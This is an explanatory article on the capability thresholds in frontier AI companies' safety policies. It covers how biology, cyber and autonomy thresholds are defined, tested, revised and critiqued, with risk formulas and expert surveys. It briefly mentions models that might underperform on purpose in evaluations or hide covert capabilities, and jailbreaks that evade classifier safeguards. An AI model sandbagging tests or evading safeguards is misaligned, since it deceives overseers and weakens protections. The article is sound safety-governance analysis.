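# Testing the Capability Thresholds in Frontier AI Safety Policies Against Evidence

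## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, described in a company's safety policy, at which the policy calls for stronger protections. The ability might be helping a person with a science degree make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step. Such thresholds are central to most frontier safety policies, the published rules by which AI companies assess and limit severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. These policies include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

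METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic released the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the policies, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found that all twelve policies include safeguards for released models, nine include capability thresholds (all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's), and eight include conditions for halting development.

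The texts also change often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, according to its version list. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

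Most of the thresholds fall into three domains: biology, cyber and autonomy. Biology thresholds, which companies usually combine with those for chemical weapons, concern models that help people make and use such weapons. Cyber thresholds concern models that automate or strengthen attacks on computer systems. Autonomy thresholds concern what AI systems could do with little human direction, above all automated AI research, where models take over the work of building their successors. Automated research is a concern because, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

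The policies cover different risks. Meta's policy, in METR's comparison, covers only cyber risks and chemical and biological risks, while Google's also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic's current table has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, two for autonomy, and none for cyberattacks.

### From threat model to safeguards

Behind the different vocabularies lies a common sequence: threat model, capability threshold, test, decision, safeguards.

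A threat model is a specific account of who could cause which harm with an AI system, and by what steps. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest example of deriving a threshold from a threat model. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. For example, a threat model might describe a small group that has the intent and some training but keeps failing because it lacks practical know-how. The threshold would then be the ability to supply that know-how. But if such groups fail for some other reason, a model could cross the threshold without making harm much more likely.

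Testers then measure how much a model can do for someone who is trying hard, so they give it tools, extra computing time and other aids. Trying to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and when it is weak the model looks safer than it is. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests in the first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

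Outsiders may work harder than Google to get weapons-related help out of a model, but Google does not expect any other group to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does itself. For its automated AI research threshold, the company may therefore look at how much its models are speeding up its own work, as well as at test scores.

People make the final decision after the tests. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats, test results and protections in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, then decide. The board is told afterwards, and must give its own approval only if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective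 analysis".

The companies' recent reports give some idea of how they document such a decision. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers threat modelling, then assessment against Google's levels, outside testing and the possibility that the model underperforms on purpose. A separate chapter covers safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses one of its autonomy threats through a chain of eight numbered claims, which is more like an argument than a test score. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient.

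The last step is safeguards, which come in two kinds. Some limit what users can get from a model, such as filters, monitoring and access rules. Others protect the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters. How much a company must do, and when, depends on which threshold the model has crossed. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

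OpenAI went through these steps in public in 2026. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber. Two weeks and several evaluations later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that, given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, which called for stronger safeguards. These included new monitoring, whose computing overhead Constantin put at about 20 percent.

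### One threshold followed through

Anthropic has a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. It applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

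"Help" in this threshold means uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that recites textbook biology fluently may give no uplift, since the textbook was already available. OpenAI defines its own, similar threshold relative to the tools people had in 2021, while Anthropic's names no comparison year.

A company can run several kinds of test to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists three for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory biology. None of these measures the threshold itself, because no one can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot succeeds in building a weapon.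 Testers instead measure pieces of the task, or harmless stand-ins, and somebody has to judge whether the results add up to "significant" help. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

If the answer is yes, or if the company cannot comfortably say no, it applies the protections. Anthropic calls the package for this threshold ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, and under its current policy it promises to maintain or improve on it. The main part is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for signs of weapons work. In the design that Anthropic published in 2024, they check the user's request and then score the answer as the model writes it, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete. Slower, more thorough monitoring takes place after the exchange. Vetted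 users with a legitimate need, such as safety testers, can get an exemption. Because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request to get past the safeguards, the company also pays outsiders to report them and has its own testers, called red teams, try to break the protections. The package also includes security controls against theft of the model's weights.

Besides Anthropic's own commitments, the policy sets a standard for the whole industry. A developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. A threshold therefore involves at least two factual claims: that a model with the described ability would make catastrophe significantly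 more likely if left unprotected, and that the threshold's protections bring the danger back down.

### Other kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is easy to confuse with three other things that people in the field also call thresholds.

A training-compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's frontier AI law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This amount is simple to check, and more computation has tended to produce more capable models. However, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, recommends using it only as a first filter. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model below the limit, and some models above it will be harmless.

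A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability and size of harm. In aviation, for example, regulators set the maximum tolerable probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct kind of limit because it refers to the harm itself. But aviation regulators can draw on long flight records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Forum points out that frontier AI lacks such historical data and could fail in new ways.

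An alert threshold is a test score, set below the capability threshold, that triggers closer examination. Google uses alert thresholds, which can also draw on expert opinion and other information, to flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is a safety margin, and its proper size is hard to know. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin, measured by how much further a model could be scaled up. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins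 with its techniques.

The Forum presents the capability threshold as a compromise that is closer to the harm than a count of computing operations and easier to measure than a probability. That seems a fair description of why companies prefer it, but setting a threshold still requires estimating risk. A company that draws its line at significant help for people with a basic technical background, rather than at slight help or help for experts, has already formed a view of how many such people might try to cause harm, what stops them now and how much damage they could do. Those estimates, or guesses, are harder to see because they are built into the threshold's wording.

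Meta makes some of this explicit by starting from the outcome. It names catastrophic results and the scenarios that could produce them, then asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The company must still judge how likely the scenarios are.

### The laws that require a policy

Setting capability thresholds began as a voluntary practice and is now partly a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in Illinois and New York (the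 RAISE Act). In Europe, the AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both SB 53 and this part of the code let companies decide where to set the thresholds.

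### Lines drawn before the data

The requirement that one tier still lie ahead of the model means companies must set thresholds early, relying heavily on judgment. Safeguards against biological or cyber threats can take a long time to build, so a company that waited for proof of danger would start too late. When the first policy appeared in 2023, companies had little to base thresholds on besides expert opinion about who might misuse a model and what was holding them back.

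Models have since reached some of these thresholds. Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic already applies the protections required at its threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

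Better tests would help a company find out which side of a threshold a model is on, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. If it is too low, filters get in researchers' way and the company pays for monitoring it does not need, with no gain in safety. A threshold that is too high allows a model that can help someone commit mass murder to be on general release with ordinary protections. Companies set the thresholds before there were data to check them against. Some data now exist, and the remaining question is which of them could show that a threshold is in the wrong place.

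## How companies set their thresholds and have changed them

Anthropic's one-sentence threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons required four decisions: which people a model might help, what harm they might do, how much help is too much, and what to compare that help with. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the same decisions and made different choices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds gives Google DeepMind's wording as of May 2025, before the company revised its definitions that September.

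| Company and date of wording | Who gets help | How much help | Toward what harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
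| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | "A low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase in ability" | Causing "a mass casualty event" | No stated baseline |

### The judgment in each part

All three companies are concerned with non-experts but define them differently. Anthropic's example, an undergraduate science degree, includes physicists and engineers who have never worked in a biology laboratory. OpenAI specifies a *relevant* background, which suggests a smaller group with a better chance of success. Google DeepMind defined the group by resources rather than education. Anthropic's 2025 wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, also specified that the attacker had funding and up to a year. The current wording specifies neither, so a tester must decide whether to assume an attacker with a free weekend or one with a budget and twelve months, and a model may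 help one far more than the other.

The companies differ even more in how they define the harm. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also requires that the person could use the weapon. For the scale of harm, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a figure from xAI of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives no figure for existing weapons. In a footnote, it explains "catastrophic risk" with examples such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Taken literally, these examples set a much higher bar than OpenAI's.

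The vaguest part of the thresholds is how much help a model must give. Every threshold that the Frontier Model Forum collected describes the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about what that means, and that this may make it hard to compare companies. A critic of OpenAI's revision complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company's wording could refer to enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

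Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand novices who try would succeed without a model, and three in a thousand would succeed with it. The model triples the success rate, but 997 in a thousand still fail. Whether that increase is significant depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, and the thresholds include neither number. Amazon's threshold is clearer in this case because it depends on whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and three in a thousand is not reliable. A model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and stay well below Amazon's on the same evidence.

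Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 wording used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta compare it with whatever else is available now. The Forum notes that if the baseline keeps moving, each new model may add little to the one before, even as the help available to an attacker grows. It says a fixed year avoids this problem but may become too rigid as the rest of the world changes. A trial whose control group uses today's internet does not directly measure OpenAI's threshold, because today's internet offers much that a novice could not have found in 2021.

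Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a further threshold for more dangerous, novel weapons. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a person. Anthropic's threshold applies when a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to Anthropic's footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programs, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

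### Who decides, and what they disclose

The companies publish more about who approves a threshold than about how they chose it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

OpenAI sets a threshold for a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company says it draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews and approves the threat models. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.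 It is less clear who now does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

Outside experts have also had some influence through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. The Forum held discussions with people from universities, companies and governments, and described an "emerging consensus" on one core threshold, which is whether a model gives non-experts significant help compared with other resources. But the companies borrow from one another, so similar wording from six of them is weaker evidence than six independent estimates of where the danger begins. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published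 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that many companies modeled their policies on Anthropic's.

Most of the estimates are not public. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documents how it decided what level of risk to accept, and almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on that question. Meta publishes threat scenarios, and xAI was the only company to set out the steps of a biological threat in its policy. Anthropic's policy has a detailed approval procedure, but no estimate of how many people with a science degree might attempt an attack, or of how many now fail for lack of knowledge. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed threat model could help an attacker. But a rough probability, or a record of how much the experts disagreed, would reveal much less.

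### How outsiders judge the thresholds

Stelling and her colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on setting numerical thresholds. No company stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

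The raters acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgment and that written commitments may not match what companies do. One rater was also the lead author of the framework on which they based the criteria, and they scored Anthropic on the policy it had before version 3.0. The particular gaps are still easy to confirm by reading the thresholds themselves. The raters also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Companies therefore have less to learn from each other in that area, and the raters suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

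Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They disagreed most with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds, with an average of -1.43. They agreed that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54) and that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21). Respondents from the private sector agreed less with the last statement, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for everyone else.

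When asked what capability thresholds should rest on, the experts preferred threat models (1.05) to uplift studies (0.61), but they also agreed that many risks have no agreed threat model (1.06). The researchers found no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold. Their survey asked about thresholds in general, so it cannot show that any particular one is wrong, and they warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Still, the results suggest that in 2024 there was no settled expert view for companies to adopt.

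### What changed, and the reasons given

The main reasons companies have given for revising thresholds other than those for autonomy are new data, inconclusive tests, a changed threat model, and competition.

Of the possible reasons for changing a threshold, new data is the hardest to find. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI attributed its 2025 revision to its own testing, advice from outside experts and "lessons from the field", a phrase too vague to identify specific evidence. No entry in Anthropic's dated log of policy versions cites a trial result or an incident as the reason for rewording a biology threshold.

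The failure of tests has had much more effect. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin, which it had no reliable way to measure, and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. It thought the danger was minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later. The same revision extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after Anthropic found that the shorter interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones.

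That revision also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, where it had previously relied on evaluations specified in advance. An inconclusive result would therefore count against releasing the model with ordinary protections.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the biology threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had already said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level. It treated the agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence that the system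 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Neither company changed the wording of its threshold in these cases, but in practice the threshold moved, because protections now began when testers could not rule out significant help. Nobody knows how far that point is below actual significant help. This approach is sensible when tests are weak, but it makes the threshold harder to check afterwards. With the protections already on, the company has less reason to find out whether the model crossed the threshold, and the public never uses an unprotected version whose misuse might show that it did.

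Most of the rewording came from changes to threat models. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. Two months later it decided that its ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to allow than a theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model anyway. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, by contrast, raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insider threats and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

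The same Google revision introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Seven months earlier, Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy divided chemical and biological weapons into existing and novel kinds and, without giving a reason, removed radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic may have come to think radiological and nuclear weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe through AI. OpenAI had already moved both threats to a category for further research, saying that areas of that kind need better threat models and measurements and noting the complications of classified information.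 Google still groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Each position may be defensible, but the companies cannot all have the same estimate of the danger.

In May 2026 Anthropic redefined the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 of its policy. Its only explanation was that the change was "to better track the threat model of concern". The new text differs from the 2025 state-program threshold in two ways that have opposite effects. It refers to a well-funded team, a less demanding actor than a state program, which would make the threshold easier to reach. But it also requires a model to be able to stand in for scarce specialists, which sounds like more than substantial uplift and would make the threshold harder to reach. Neither version includes an estimate, so a reader cannot tell whether a given model is more or less likely to cross the new threshold than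 the old one.

Competition has changed what companies commit to do when a model crosses a threshold more than it has changed the thresholds themselves. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic came to make more allowance for competitors. In 2023, its policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 starts with more modest commitments, which Anthropic will add to if competitors add to theirs or if it has a clear lead. This version also drops language implying that Anthropic would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low.

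Anthropic's 2025 policy called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 at the higher threshold for novel weapons. The company now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. It only recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security able to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, and does not commit to doing so alone.

### Learning or moving the goalposts

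Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by arguing that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, set out this reasoning in a post. Williams and Freund report that he also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and claimed that the highest security standards are not currently possible.

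The argument about incentives is strong, but it also casts doubt on earlier decisions. If the consequences of crossing a threshold gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed it, outsiders should place less trust in its past conclusions of that kind. The same would apply to any company whose thresholds still trigger burdensome requirements. Version 3.0 ought to make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but partly because the admission now requires less of the company.

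Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the revision and became more positive. They accept that the collective problem is real, and they think admitting constraints is better than retaining promises the company would not honor. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and they value its new Risk Reports. Their main worry is that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, though this objection is weaker because they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

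Harsher critics question whether companies deserve this much benefit of the doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's 2025 revision downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, and warned that its change log was incomplete. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's policy. In February, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" share unredacted publications with such teams. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it might do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for weakening these commitments.

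They also object to clauses that let a company judge its safeguards by what its competitors do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had such clauses. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has, standards can fall everywhere without anyone deciding that the danger is smaller. A threshold can loosen in much the same way if its baseline is whatever tools are currently available, because the baseline rises as those tools improve.

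The timing of two changes at Anthropic adds to the suspicion. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one, arguing that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. On May 14 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must cover, about a week before it first put that standard into effect. The timing alone proves little, because a company is bound to find faults in a rule when it first has to apply it, but that is also when loosening the rule is most convenient.

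Judging by the published reasons, dropping the sixfold margin looks like learning, because Anthropic disclosed that its own tests had failed to establish the margin and explained why it could not fix them. Security specialists could at least dispute its argument about insiders, that theft adds little to the danger. The removal of nuclear and radiological weapons came with no argument, and the redefinition of novel weapons came with hardly any.

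That last threshold is nevertheless easier to check than the one it replaced, because Anthropic now states that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. If biosecurity researchers found that well-funded teams with access to leading specialists still usually fail because of problems with materials, equipment or practical skill, the threshold would be based on the wrong barrier.

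## What would make a threshold right or wrong

A company can identify the right barrier and still put the threshold in the wrong place. When it decides that a model has reached a threshold and needs stronger protections, it is relying on four claims:

1. The test measures the ability. A model that does well on questions about laboratory biology can really help with laboratory work, and a model that does badly cannot.
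2. The ability gives real people uplift. The people described in the threshold do better with the model than without it, on the whole task and not only on the parts that testers can observe.
3. The uplift raises expected harm. Enough people would try, and enough of them would get further than before, to make deaths or damage more likely.
4. The added harm is more than people should tolerate, given the model's benefits and the cost of the protections.

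Data can help test the first three claims. Testers can check whether benchmark scores predict performance in a laboratory, and they can run trials comparing people with and without a model. Records of past attacks give some idea of how many people try and why they fail. But evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Novices in a trial might do far better with a model while expected harm barely changes, because almost nobody with their training wants to kill.

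No experiment can settle the fourth claim, because somebody has to decide how much danger is worth accepting. Facts such as how often filters turn away legitimate researchers can only inform that decision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, break it into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Regulators in other industries have set very different limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Better accident data would not remove these differences, because the limits are choices about how much risk to accept rather than estimates of how likely an accident is.

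### Putting a number on the added harm

The third claim can be written as a formula:

added annual harm = attempts per year × rise in the chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 50 people or groups a year attempt a biological attack, a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, and a success kills 100,000 people. The added harm is 50 × 4/10,000 × 100,000, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. That average comes from an extra 2 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000, so most years would have no added deaths.

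If the number of attempts and the rise in the chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be anything from 20 to 200,000 deaths a year. Errors of that size are easy to make when nobody has counted the attempts or measured the chance of success.

Experience can narrow the range only at the top. At the high end, the world would see about two successful attacks a year, and the chance of two years in a row without one would be less than 2 percent. If 2,000 were the right figure, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 78 percent, and if 20 were right, ten such years would be nearly certain. A decade without an attack would therefore be little help in choosing between 20 and 2,000, and even less if companies had kept their safeguards on throughout.

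The formula also leaves out any rise in the number of attempts, and more people may try if a model makes success more likely. If attempts in the example doubled to 100, the added harm would be 4,500 deaths a year, more than twice the original figure. A trial that measures only how well people perform would not detect this rise.

Righetti (2025) made such an estimate for GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, looking at individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti supposed that a trial had found that AI raised the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could do the necessary laboratory work by ten percentage points, and that an expert panel had judged AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and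 expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 around the higher figure. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths a year, with a similarly wide range.

Even without AI, the range extends to 35,000 deaths a year, well above the central estimate with AI. The sevenfold increase is still better supported than either total, because both totals rest on much the same guesses about how deadly an epidemic would be and how likely an attack is to start one, and errors in those guesses largely cancel in the ratio. But a limit on tolerable harm has to be compared with a total, and the totals depend on numbers that no trial of novices can measure. For example, Righetti assumes that in a given year about 0.3 in a million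 of the laboratory biologists able to carry out such an attack would try.

Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that the model in this scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition gives a size of harm without a probability, so it is unclear whether a rare catastrophe that averages 12,000 deaths a year should count.

### Two errors and a rule for acting

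While the evidence is weak, nobody can be sure that a threshold is neither too high nor too low, but a company can decide which error it would rather risk.

Let F be the cost of needless safeguards. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that safeguards would have prevented, less what they would have cost. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, a company that adds safeguards can expect to waste (1 − p) × F, and a company that does not can expect to lose p × M. Acting is better when the second amount is larger, which is when

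p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger is as bad as imposing needless safeguards, the company should apply safeguards when danger is more likely than not. If missing the danger is 50 times as bad, it should apply them when the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. If the safeguards would stop only half the harm, that cut-off rises to about 4 percent.

This rule would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI switched on protections in 2025 for models that they could not show to be dangerous. But neither company's published standard states a probability. Anthropic's is that it cannot rule out danger, and OpenAI's is that it lacks definitive evidence of danger. One careful person might use either phrase for a 1 percent chance of danger, and another for a 30 percent chance.

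Under this rule, it also matters who decides. Needless safeguards cost the company and its customers money, while most of the people harmed by a miss would be strangers. Suppose a company bears all of F but counts only a tenth of M. If M is 50 times F, the company's cut-off rises from 2 percent to about 17 percent, and it will knowingly release models without the safeguards the public would want. Koessler and her colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limits on risk, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives.

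M is as uncertain as the harm estimate behind it. Suppose M is 50 times F when the expected toll is 2,000 deaths, and is proportional to the toll. The cut-off would be 67 percent at 20 deaths and 0.02 percent at 200,000. The usual approach is to use the average toll. If those three tolls were equally likely, the average would be about 67,000, nearly all of it from the highest figure, so the case for acting would rest mostly on the figure with the least evidence behind it.

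This rule counts expected deaths, so it treats one attack that kills 100,000 people as no worse than a hundred that kill 1,000 each. Some regulators are more cautious about large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be at least a hundred times less likely, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely.

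### From benchmark tasks to estimates of harm

Companies mostly have test scores, not counts of attackers or deaths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of estimating those counts from test scores. The SaferAI group developed the method on cyberattacks, where there is more data than in biology.

The modelers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, which they narrow by asking which are plausible, which have been common and where AI is likely to matter. They then split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They break down the chance of success further by the steps an attacker must complete, because an expert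 can judge one step more easily than a whole attack.

The third stage is to estimate every quantity for a world with little or no use of AI, using incident reports, past cases and other statistics, and then have an expert check the estimates. To test whether such checks work, the group secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person reviewing one model.

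Next the modelers choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for each quantity that AI might change. They rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts: if this were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve, how likely would a criminal group with full access to that model be to complete this step of the attack? Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and can then revise them. The result is a table that converts a model's test performance into attackers' estimated chances of success. A trial result could later replace some of the guesses.

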